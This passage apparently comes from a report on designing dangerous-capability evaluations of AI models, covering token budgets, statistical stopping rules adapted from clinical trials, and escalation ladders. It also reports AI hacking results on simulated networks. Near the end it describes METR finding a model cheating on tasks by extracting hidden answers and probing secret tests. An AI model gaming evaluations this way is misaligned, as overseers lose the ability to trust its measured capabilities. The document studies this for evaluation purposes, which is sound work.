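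A tester who allows 1 million tokens on software tasks may therefore miss a lot, while one who allows 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro misses almost nothing. Readers often can't tell how many tokens a test allowed. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results, and 42 gave no token limit.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, they also gained more from each increase in budget once they had begun to succeed. If testers measured their allowance for untried compute on last year's model, it may therefore be too small for this year's.

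### Measuring a plateau

To judge whether a capability curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

*g*_cap = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Here *y* is the percentage of attempts that have succeeded by a given budget, and cap is the largest budget tested. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, *g*_cap estimates the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens from the last doubling. The researchers describe the remaining growth as weak if *g*_cap is below 1, and call this cut-off a descriptive convention.

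By this measure, TerminalBench scores were still rising at the limit for all six models, and so were scores on the hacking exercises for all ten models. All six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

A plan could adopt the cut-off as a stopping rule, but the rule's strictness would depend on the number of attempts. With 500 attempts, such as 100 tasks tried five times each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points and gives a *g*_cap of 0.7. Two late successes give a *g*_cap of 1.3, so testers would have to raise the budget. With 60 attempts, one late success adds 1.7 points and gives a *g*_cap of 5.5. In any test with 332 attempts or fewer, one late success exceeds the cut-off, so the rule becomes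 "stop if nothing succeeded in the second half". With so few attempts, a second half without successes can easily happen by luck. The plan should therefore state both the number of attempts and the number of late successes permitted.

The Last Ones shows how strict the rule can become. It has 32 steps, or 160 across five runs. One extra step in the second half of the budget gives a *g*_cap of 2.1, so a model counts as levelled off only if none of its five runs gained a step between 50 and 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed unable to get further, and Mythos Preview, which stopped at a high but incomplete score. The result for Mythos Preview, at least, differs from the view in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which suggested in May that performance on AISI's ranges would probably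 keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

A flat curve may also mean that the model hasn't started to succeed. If testers had stopped The Last Ones at 10 million tokens and counted only complete attacks, which need 30 million, they would have recorded zero at both 5 million and 10 million and met the cut-off. Counting completed steps would have shown that the models were making progress. If a task has no steps to count, the plan should not let testers stop because of a plateau at or near zero. McFadyen and colleagues treat a model as having started once its success rate passes 5%, which would be a reasonable minimum.

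A cap on turns or a time limit can also flatten the curve. If it ends every run before the token budget is used up, doubling that budget does nothing. Before testers accept a plateau, they should check that no other limit in the set-up caused it.

### A threshold between two budgets

AISI illustrates the danger of a small budget with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. In its own tests, success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If the model in the illustration follows that pattern, the curve between the two budgets is:

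success = 5% + 17.9 × log₁₀(budget ÷ 2 million)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 points. The model scores 17.5% at 10 million tokens and crosses a threshold of 20% near 14 million, so stopping the test at 10 million would miss that crossing. The plateau measure would have shown that the score was still rising, because *g*_cap at 10 million is about 18. A wide safety margin would also have accounted for this, but a tester who ran only the 2-million-token test would have needed a margin of more than 15 points for compute alone.

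AISI's *time horizons* vary even more with the budget. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability, which AISI sets at 80%. In July, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon on its short hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its threshold at eight-hour tasks, the same models would be far below it at the smaller budget and well above it at the larger one. The 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

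AISI had kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that results stayed comparable over time, and in May it said that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. A tester who wants to track progress can do the same, but should not use the resulting score to give a model the all-clear. The limit also affects forecasts. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so a developer that relies on small budgets may reach its threshold sooner than it expects.

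A generous token limit can also become too small within months. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median attempt used 73.1 million tokens. AISI's March limit of 50 million would have cut off at least half of those attempts, lowering the success rate from 1.00 to 0.50 or less.

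The models had some help, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

### Stopping at the lowest cost per success

Irregular proposed measuring the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests testers look for the budget where the cost per success is lowest, since there they can learn the most about a model's capability without overspending.

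In a test of a dangerous capability, the budget that needs the fewest tokens per success can be much too small. In AISI's illustration, if every attempt uses its whole budget, a 2-million-token budget gives a 5% success rate, so each success takes 40 million tokens. The minimum is 37 million tokens per success, at a budget of about 3 million, where the model succeeds 8% of the time. At a budget of 50 million, each success takes 167 million tokens, but the model succeeds 30% of the time. A tester who stopped at about 3 million would report 8%, well below the 20% threshold that the model passes with the larger budget.

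Cost per success is still useful for judging who could afford an attack. A criminal who wants to break into hundreds of small companies may care a great deal about it, while a state that wants one particular network won't. Help Net Security reports $429 per solve for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, which is cheap for either.

### Setting the budget by reach or by task length

AISI is working on *minimum informative budgets*, which it plans to find by checking whether a model's reach (the difficulty of the tasks it can solve) has stopped rising with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two independent attempts solve it, so testers don't have to raise the budget because of a single lucky success.

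A rule based on reach could still stop too soon. Suppose a model solves 12 of 20 tasks in two out of five attempts each and never solves the other 8, for an average score of 0.24. If a larger budget let it solve the same 12 tasks in four out of five attempts, its reach would be unchanged but its score would be 0.48. If the threshold is an average success rate, the rule must also require that reliability has stopped rising.

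Evaluators can also set the budget based on how long a task takes a person. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. This minimum rose with human time, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

By this trend, a similar attack that takes an expert 40 hours, twice as long as The Last Ones, would need at least 49 to 60 million tokens. AISI's rough estimate for week-long work is far higher, in the billions, so the trend is too loose to set a precise limit and is better for ruling out budgets that are obviously too small. It shows that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most important ones in a test of dangerous capabilities.

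The trend describes the cheapest success on record, so an ordinary attempt needs a larger budget. METR's older rule of budgeting twice the human cost allows much more, at least for hacking. If an expert costs $100 an hour, the rule allows $4,000 for one attempt at The Last Ones, about fifty times the $80 or so that AISI's runs cost.

### Predicting long runs from short ones

Long runs are expensive, so AISI is also developing ways to forecast performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. The evidence so far suggests that testers should make these forecasts cautiously and only for groups of runs.

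Research agents, which try to improve a result over many hours, make progress in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models and a statistical forecaster could predict the rest of such a run from its first 5 to 20%. None did better than assuming that the score would stay where it was. However, GPT-5.6 Sol got better at ranking tasks by their remaining room for improvement when it saw more runs of each task. Its ranking score rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. Testers could use such a ranking to decide which tasks should get a larger budget first, but not to predict a task's final score.

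Repeated attempts are easier to predict. If a model solves a task with probability *p* in one attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to use between one and a hundred attempts per task to forecast the results of up to a thousand. Testers have to calculate the chance of success for each task separately and then average the results. Suppose a model solves one task 20% of the time and another never. In ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second, for an average of 45%. Calculating from the average single-attempt success rate of 10% would overestimate this at 65%. A forecast can also be too low, because a task that the model failed in all ten attempts may still have a small chance of success that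 would matter over a thousand.

Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from scores of zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving models hints and recording how accuracy depends on both the amount of hinting and the model's general capability. It found that this predicts benchmark accuracy better than capability alone. When using an escalation ladder, testers should worry more about a model that succeeds with one small hint than about one that fails even with many, although both score zero without help.

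It is safer to complete long runs first and read the results for smaller budgets from them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this method because it compares the same model on the same runs. It also shows why the long runs have to come first. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on a set of hacking exercises, but the testers had run it with a low limit, so they had little data beyond that limit. One long run can supply a whole capability curve without further runs. The curve may be slightly too low at small budgets, because an agent that expects 50 million tokens may work less urgently than one told it has 2 million.

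*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by ending a run when software predicts that it will fail. On three benchmarks, this greatly reduced token use while largely preserving the agents' scores. The late successes that AISI found make early halting risky when a test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a hacking run that looks hopeless at 10 million tokens may succeed at 40 million. A plan that permits early halting could count each halted run as a success. If 12 of 60 attempts succeed and the software halts 6 others, the score to compare with the limit is 18 out of 60, or 0.30, rather than 0.20.

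### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers can use a compute budget for one long attempt or divide it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.50 | 0.78 | 23,000 tokens |
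| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.42 | 0.61 | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 0.66 | 0.72 | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 0.63 | 0.65 | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.67 | 0.70 | 23–30 million tokens |

Splitting the budget into short attempts helped most on the question-and-answer benchmarks, where a model can reach an answer quickly. On the other three benchmarks, a model has to do a lot of work before it can succeed, so splitting a small budget leaves every attempt too short. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

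The best way to divide a budget between longer runs and more attempts may change as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but past a certain point a longer run was no better than fresh attempts. The study uses this point to choose the number and length of runs. Testers can find it on their development tasks, then fix both choices before the scored run.

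An attacker with enough money can make ten long attempts and doesn't have to choose between longer attempts and more attempts. For the well-funded group, the limit per attempt and the number of attempts should both be high. Comparing the two at a fixed total matters more for an attacker whose account allows only a certain number of tokens.

All these figures depend on someone being able to recognise the successful attempt. McFadyen and colleagues generally credited a model with its best answer, even when the model had no means of identifying it. When they scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

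### What feedback adds

Telling a model whether its answer was correct made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where attempts after the first raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no clear effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

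Feedback can matter more than extra tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of using the same token budget on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. At 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while a single agent that revised its work using feedback solved 58%. At 5,000 tokens, the independent answers still solved about 78%, but the agent solved 93%. The study is small and its budgets are tiny by current standards, but it shows that one way of using a model can level off while another, on the same tasks with the same budget, keeps improving.

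The test should give the model the same feedback an attacker would get. Both of AISI's cyber benchmarks signalled success to the model, which is reasonable because a hacker would know at once that an attack had worked. Real feedback on work with pathogens is slow, so marking each reply immediately in a test could overstate what the model would achieve.

Testers should also record how each attempt ended. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, at least 92% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model was repeating itself, and very few ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out. A larger budget can directly help only the attempts that ran out of tokens. Suppose 20 of 60 attempts succeed, 4 run out of tokens and 36 end in repetition. Even if all 4 would have succeeded with more tokens, the score would rise only from 0.33 to 0.40. To help the other 36, testers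 need a different prompt or scaffold, and should then measure the curve again.

### What long runs cost

AISI reports that runs with its limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550. For comparison, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks.

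Published prices can make long runs look far more expensive than they are. *Hinted Scaling Laws* estimates that one cyber-range run of 100 million tokens costs $3,000 to $5,000, by pricing every token at $30 or $50 per million. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168 for 73.1 million tokens, or about $2.30 per million. This is probably because most tokens in a long run are earlier text that the model rereads, and developers charge much less for this than for new text. Testers should therefore estimate costs from a few pilot runs.

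At $168 each, twelve runs of a hacking test cost about $2,000 in compute, a small part of METR's $2 million limit. Time may be the tighter constraint, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6. Testers can run attempts side by side, but they can't shorten a single attempt, and they may need several rounds to fix bugs. An outside tester with one week of access might fit in only two or three rounds of 42.6-hour runs. Costs are also rising for the largest evaluations, and AISI says some need hundreds of millions of tokens.

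### A rule for raising the budget

The plateau measure has a further weakness as a stopping rule, which is that it ignores the threshold. A model that scores 0.05 and gains 5 points per tenfold increase may be safely below a threshold of 0.50, while a model that scores 0.48 may cross it with very slow growth. A better rule projects the score to the budget that the attacker could afford:

projected score = *s* + *g* × log₁₀(*A* ÷ *B*)

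where *s* is the score at the tested budget *B*, *g* is the growth per tenfold increase as a fraction, and *A* is the attacker's budget. Testers compare the projected score with the all-clear limit, which already allows for other untried methods, future methods and measurement error.

Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 0.22 at 25 million tokens and 0.26 at 50 million, and the limit is 0.35, as in the earlier example. The growth is 0.04 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.13 per tenfold increase. If the attacker can use 100 million tokens per attempt, the projected score is 0.30 and testing can stop. If the attacker can use 500 million, the projected score is 0.39 and the testers must raise the budget. The plateau measure is 13 in both cases, so under the cut-off of 1 the testers would have continued unnecessarily in the first case.

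The projection assumes that performance grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget. AISI's cyber results support this, and *When Agents Slow Down* reports growth no faster than that at large budgets. But a model that has barely begun to succeed may improve suddenly, so the rule should apply only once the success rate has passed 5%. Below that, testers should keep raising the budget until the model starts to succeed or they reach the attacker's budget. They should also limit how far they project. Ten times the tested budget seems reasonable, though no study has established a safe distance. The plan must also correct for repeated checks of the curve, since each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result.

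The attacker's budget also needs a date, because the same money buys more tokens as prices fall. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest budget models can benefit from has also grown over time. If the price per token halves within a year, an attacker with $1,000 can buy twice as many tokens, which adds 0.04 to the projected score in the example above. The developer should redo the calculation whenever it renews an all-clear. If the testers can't afford the budget the rule requires, the result is inconclusive, even if the curve looked flat when the money ran out.

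## Statistical rules for stopping, escalating and declaring a result

A score from a hundred tasks is an estimate, and a second run of the same test will usually give a slightly different score. METR found that results can vary a lot between runs even with the same agent and prompts. Testers therefore report a *confidence interval* around the score, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate in, say, 95% of tests.

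METR uses this interval to decide whether to rerun the tasks or treat the model as above the threshold. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below the threshold, the testers run every task once, then rerun them all as often as necessary until the 95% interval lies below the threshold. METR requires them to correct for early stopping. Without that correction, the rule would clear too many models.

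### Why repeated looks need a correction

If a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold, a single test gives a false all-clear about 2.5% of the time, because a 95% interval misses the true rate in 5% of tests and lies entirely below it in about half of those. If the interval includes the threshold and the testers run the tasks again, there is another chance of a false all-clear. Each *look*, meaning each time the testers calculate the interval and decide whether to stop, adds to the overall probability of this error.

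Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, showed that researchers who compare two equally good treatments, and test for a difference at the 5% level each time they look at the data, find a false difference in 8% of trials with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 53% with a thousand. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe had calculated the effect exactly for pass-or-fail results in 1969, and Pocock reports that broadly similar figures hold for any type of outcome.

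In a capability test, about half of the 14% would be false all-clears, so five uncorrected looks raise the risk of a false all-clear from 2.5% to about 7%. In the other half, the developer would add safeguards that it may not need. A tester who ignored every interval above the threshold and kept rerunning the test until one fell below it would eventually clear a model whose true score was exactly at the threshold. Extra looks add less risk of a false all-clear if the model is well above the threshold, because more data pull the score towards its true value.

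### Stricter limits for each look

Cancer researchers had the same problem in the 1970s. Pocock reported a survey in which researchers in 33 of 40 trials had analysed their results before the trial ended. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Pocock's remedy was a *group sequential design*, in which researchers analyse the results after each group of patients and use a stricter significance level than usual each time. For five looks, he replaced the 5% level with 1.58%, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. He applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it missed the 1.58% level, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

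O'Brien and Fleming proposed limits that are extremely strict at first and relax later. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* defines both methods. If *z* is the distance between the score and the threshold, measured in standard errors, then at look *k* of *K* the testers stop when

Pocock: *z* ≥ *c*

O'Brien–Fleming: *z* ≥ *c* × √(*K* ÷ *k*)

For five looks and an overall two-sided error of 5%, *c* is 2.41 for Pocock and 2.04 for O'Brien–Fleming. The table applies these limits to a test with a threshold of 20% and 100 new tasks at each look. It shows roughly the highest score that allows an all-clear.

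| Tasks so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 14.5% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| 300 | 15.5% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| 400 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| 500 | 16.5% | 15.7% | 16.4% |

Both methods have the same overall error. Pocock's limits save money when a model is far below the threshold, because testers can often stop after 100 tasks. Stopping that early is almost impossible with the O'Brien–Fleming limits, but their final limit is only slightly stricter than it would be without early looks. Pocock's method is therefore better suited to tests with expensive runs, such as long network attacks, and O'Brien–Fleming to tests with cheap ones.

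Correcting for repeated looks at the data requires only a slightly larger sample. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that, for pass-or-fail data, uncorrected stopping raised a 5% false-positive rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. The O'Brien–Fleming limits kept the rate close to 5%. With one early look, they increased the maximum sample size by between 0.4% and 3.8%.

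These two methods assume evenly spaced looks. *Error spending* is more flexible, because the plan sets how much of the permitted error testers may have used after any share of the tasks. If the total is 2.5% and the plan spreads it evenly, testers who look after 40% of the tasks may have used up to 1%. They can look earlier or later than planned, for example because a server failed, as long as they don't choose the moment based on the results.

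A plan also needs a maximum number of tasks. In a method Abraham Wald published in 1945, which was used for wartime quality control, testing continues until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that few clinical trials adopted it because testing may continue without a decision when the truth lies between the two hypotheses.

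Researchers may also stop a trial for *futility*, when it is unlikely to show that the drug works. Testers can likewise stop a capability test when an all-clear has become unlikely. Suppose the plan allows at most 29 successes in 200 tasks, and the model has already succeeded on 24 of the first 100. To get the all-clear, it could succeed on at most 5 of the remaining 100, and even a model with a true success rate of 10% would stay within that limit only about 6% of the time. The testers can save the compute and treat the model as above the threshold. Stopping for this reason can never produce a false all-clear, but it will sometimes deny a safe model the clearance it would have received.

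### What drug regulators want fixed in advance

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the closest thing to an official standard for tests that change course as results arrive. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and companies, drafted it. It covers only changes planned before the trial begins, and under it researchers should specify and justify several things in advance. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent of each for a capability test.

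| What a trial must fix | Equivalent in a capability test |
|---|---|
| Number and timing of early analyses | Looks on each rung, and the number of tasks before each |
| Type of change | More tasks, a larger token budget or a move up a rung |
| Expected rule for the change | The score that triggers each one |
| Statistical methods for early and final results | The formula for the interval and the correction for repeated looks |
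| The exact quantity to estimate | The success rate with a named set-up and budget |
| Protection of the trial's integrity | Who may see held-out scores, and when |

The statistician Klim McPherson argued in 1974 that the protocol should state the number and timing of looks at the data, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The draft guidance gives a reason for the protocol to cover changes in the number of participants too. If researchers choose a new sample size based on the effect seen so far, and then analyse the trial as if they had not, they can more than double the rate of false positives.

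Who sees interim results matters because people behave differently once they know how a trial is going. The FDA recommends that only an independent committee see the accumulating results for each treatment. A testing team can easily do something similar by having one person run the held-out tasks while the people who improve the scaffold see only the development scores.

The guidance also recommends making futility rules *nonbinding*, so that researchers can continue past them without raising the false-positive rate. A capability test can do the same if its all-clear limits assume that nobody will ever stop for futility. If the limits were set slightly looser on the expectation that the futility rule would remove some dangerous models early, a tester who ignored the rule would break the test's error-rate guarantee.

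E20 is still a draft as far as public announcements show, and it leaves existing rules in force, including the FDA's 2019 guidance. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists only one final guideline from the council's June 2026 meeting, an annex on good clinical practice. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies object to part of the draft, arguing that researchers would have to do more to justify an adaptive trial than a fixed one. A ladder is adaptive, so its designers can't avoid that work, but they can keep it small by allowing only one or two looks per rung.

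Some statisticians would reject the correction altogether. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with an earlier estimate of how likely each success rate is, and its conclusion doesn't depend on how often anyone looked at the data. The FDA still applies the same principles to Bayesian trials. A developer that prefers a Bayesian rule can simulate its whole plan on imaginary models exactly at the threshold and report how often the plan clears them.

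### Rerunning old tasks and adding new ones

METR's rule asks testers to run the same tasks again, whereas the group sequential limits assume that every look adds independent results. Rerunning a task removes the luck of a particular run but not the luck of having picked that task. With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each, the standard error of the score is

√((*b* + *w* ÷ *m*) ÷ *n*)

where *b* is the variance between tasks, because some are easier than others, and *w* is the variance between runs of the same task. For a model with a true score of 20%, *b* and *w* add up to 0.16. If they are equal, one run of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.0 points. Five runs of each task reduce this to 3.1 points, and no number of reruns can bring it below 2.8. Running 500 different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.8.

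A tester who treats five runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent results will report an interval that is much too narrow. If the developer defines the threshold as the score on exactly these 100 tasks, reruns are enough, because the result doesn't have to generalise to other tasks. Usually, though, the tasks represent a wider class, such as attacks on company networks, so testers should reserve some tasks for later analyses.

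### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

All the looks on one rung estimate the same quantity, such as the model's success rate with a browser and 10 million tokens. The next rung changes the tools or the budget, so it measures a different quantity, and testers can't pool results from the two rungs. If a model scores 5% with a plain prompt and 30% with tools, the average of 17.5% is below a threshold of 20%, even though the model passed the threshold with tools.

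Drug researchers face a similar difficulty when they change a trial's main outcome partway through. In one scenario in *Group-Sequential Designs With an Externally-Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, a naive test had a false-positive rate of about 6%, while a corrected test kept it near 2.5%. A ladder needs no such correction for an all-clear if the model must pass every rung.

Statisticians call the reasoning behind this the *intersection–union* argument. An all-clear is false if the model's true success rate reaches the threshold on at least one of the rungs tested. Suppose it does so on the rung with tools. The model will then pass a test with a 5% error rate on that rung at most 5% of the time. Because the developer can clear the model only if it passes on every rung, the other rungs can only make a false all-clear less likely, even if the results on different rungs are closely related.

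The argument fails if testers may clear a model as soon as it passes on any rung. A model with a true rate of 20% on each of four independent rungs would then have four chances to pass by luck. With the limits worked out below, it would pass on at least one rung about 17% of the time.

Testers raise the risk of a false all-clear if they add an unplanned look at the results on an existing rung, but not if they add an unplanned rung, because the model then has one more test to pass.

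### A hundred tasks and a threshold of 20%

Suppose the testers have 100 independent held-out tasks, run each once, and want at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. If the model's true rate is exactly 20%, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of *x* successes is

C(100, *x*) × 0.2^*x* × 0.8^(100 − *x*)

where C(100, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* tasks out of 100. Adding up these probabilities gives a 4.7% chance of 13 or fewer successes and an 8.0% chance of 14 or fewer, so 13 is the highest score that supports an all-clear. At the other end, the chance of 28 or more successes is 3.4%, and the chance of 27 or more is 5.6%.

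| Successes out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | Supports an all-clear |
| 14 to 27 | Undecided |
| 28 to 100 | Shows that the model has crossed the threshold |

These limits allow a 5% chance of error on each side, while METR's 95% interval allows 2.5%. METR's interval is therefore stricter than a developer needs to be 95% confident of an all-clear.

METR suggests much higher confidence for capabilities with a high chance of catastrophe. But it argues that going from 95% to 99% usually matters little, because most of the doubt is about where the threshold should be, and a model that wrongly passes is probably only just above it. In this example, requiring 99% confidence would lower the limit from 13 successes to 10, as would keeping 95% and moving the threshold to 17%. A developer's time is probably better spent debating the threshold, since the test results can't establish whether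 20% was sensible.

The limit of 13 successes also leaves out the allowance for untried and future methods. If that allowance is 8 points, the testers have to show that the model's success rate is below 12%, and the limit falls to 6 successes. For the final all-clear, they compare the score on every rung with the limit for the last rung they reached.

A score low enough for an all-clear is also likely to underestimate the model's true rate. A model with a true rate of 15% gets 13 or fewer successes in about 35% of tests, and its average score in those tests is about 11%. The FDA warns of the same bias in trials that stop early, because they stop when the data happen to be extreme. Anyone who uses the score to forecast the next model's score should correct for this bias.

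### False alarms across several rungs

Requiring a pass on every rung helps prevent unsafe models from being cleared, but safe models fail more often as the number of rungs grows. This table gives the chance of 13 or fewer successes on a single rung and on every rung of a four-rung ladder, assuming that each rung uses separate tasks and that results are independent across rungs.

| True success rate on every rung | Passes one rung | Passes all four |
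|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 88% | 59% |
| 15% | 35% | 1.5% |

A model at 10%, half the threshold, would miss an all-clear in about two out of five tests. It would almost never score 28 or more, so the result in those tests would usually be "undecided" on one rung. The developer would still have to test more or pay for safeguards. Developers who expect this may press for a shorter ladder or a higher threshold, but a second look on each rung is a better way to fix the problem.

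With two looks, Pocock's method lowers the first limit from 13 to 12 successes in 100, and allows at most 29 in 200 at the second look. A model with a 10% success rate then passes one rung about 98% of the time and all four about 94%. On roughly four rungs out of five, it will pass after the first 100 tasks, so the testers won't need the other 100.

Using the same 100 tasks on every rung also reduces false alarms. A task that is hard with a plain prompt is often hard with tools, so the results tend to rise and fall together. The chance that the 10% model passes all four rungs would then be between 59% and 88%, reaching 88% if the four results always agreed. The 5% limit on false all-clears still holds, because the intersection–union argument doesn't require independence.

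Reusing tasks has two drawbacks. First, four passes are weaker evidence than they look. The chance that four independent sets of tasks would all clear a model at 20% is about five in a million, but if reused tasks give the same result on every rung, the chance is 4.7%, the same as for a single test. Second, testers who see which held-out tasks failed on one rung may adjust the next scaffold to suit those tasks, which turns them into development tasks. If a plan reuses tasks, the people working on elicitation should not see the results until the last rung is finished.

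Errors build up differently when testers want to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, because reaching the limit on any one rung is enough. A model with a true success rate just under 20% has about a 13% chance of scoring 28 or more at least once across four independent rungs. Requiring 30 successes instead of 28 keeps that chance below 5%. A developer can reasonably leave the limit at 28 if the only consequence of reaching it is that the developer adds safeguards. The higher limit is fairer if a regulator might use the result to fine a company or block a release.

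### What to do with an undecided score

A score between 14 and 27 can mean that the test was too small or that the model is close to the threshold. Adding tasks on the same rung helps if the test was too small, but testers need a higher rung to find out what better tools would add.

The plan should specify whether testers first take the second look or climb to the next rung. If climbing takes little work, for example because the next rung only adds a scaffold they have already built, they can climb first and return to the second look later if they still need it. A score of 30 on the higher rung would make it unnecessary. If the next rung needs fine-tuning and two more weeks, they should take the second look first, because it may show that the model has already crossed the threshold.

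The best score on any rung counts, so a low score on a higher rung doesn't settle an inconclusive score on a lower one. If a model succeeds on 17 tasks with a simple scaffold, which is inconclusive, and on 9 with a complicated one, the testers still have to settle the first result with new tasks or treat the model as above the threshold.

### Choosing the best of many set-ups

Reporting the best of many prompts or scaffolds inflates the score, and the FDA warns of the same bias in trials that pick the most promising of several treatments partway through. Suppose testers run twenty equally good set-ups on separate sets of 100 held-out tasks, and the model's true success rate is 10% with each. There is about a 93% chance that at least one set-up scores 14 or higher, which would make the result for a fairly safe model look undecided.

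If testers instead choose the set-up using development tasks and score it once on held-out tasks, the 10% model passes 88% of the time.

This makes false alarms rarer, but it can hide a real danger if the testers choose the weaker set-up. Suppose one set-up has a true rate of 25% and another 10%, and the testers compare them on 20 development tasks. If they break ties at random, they will pick the weaker one about one time in ten. When they do, the held-out run will probably clear a model that is above the threshold.

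A plan can guard against this by testing the model on the held-out tasks with the best two or three set-ups and requiring it to pass with all of them. By the intersection–union argument, the false all-clear rate then needs no correction for multiple testing, but there will be a few more false alarms. The set-ups should also differ in design, since three versions of one prompt would probably share the same weakness.

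Tuning too closely to the development tasks can also lower the held-out score. METR recommends testing a less closely tuned agent if this seems to have happened. A plan can reserve one of the two or three places for such an agent.

### Fixing how runs are scored

Testers can change the result by deciding afterwards what counts as a success, even when the tasks, set-up and limits are fixed. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task, and hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about another task's secret tests.

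METR was estimating the model's time horizon at 50% reliability, where AISI uses 80%. The same runs gave three very different answers:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a developer had set a threshold of 50 hours, the standard method would have supported clearing the model. Discarding the runs would have left the result undecided, and counting them as successes would have put the estimate more than five times above the threshold. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI that the model was not far beyond others in software and research.

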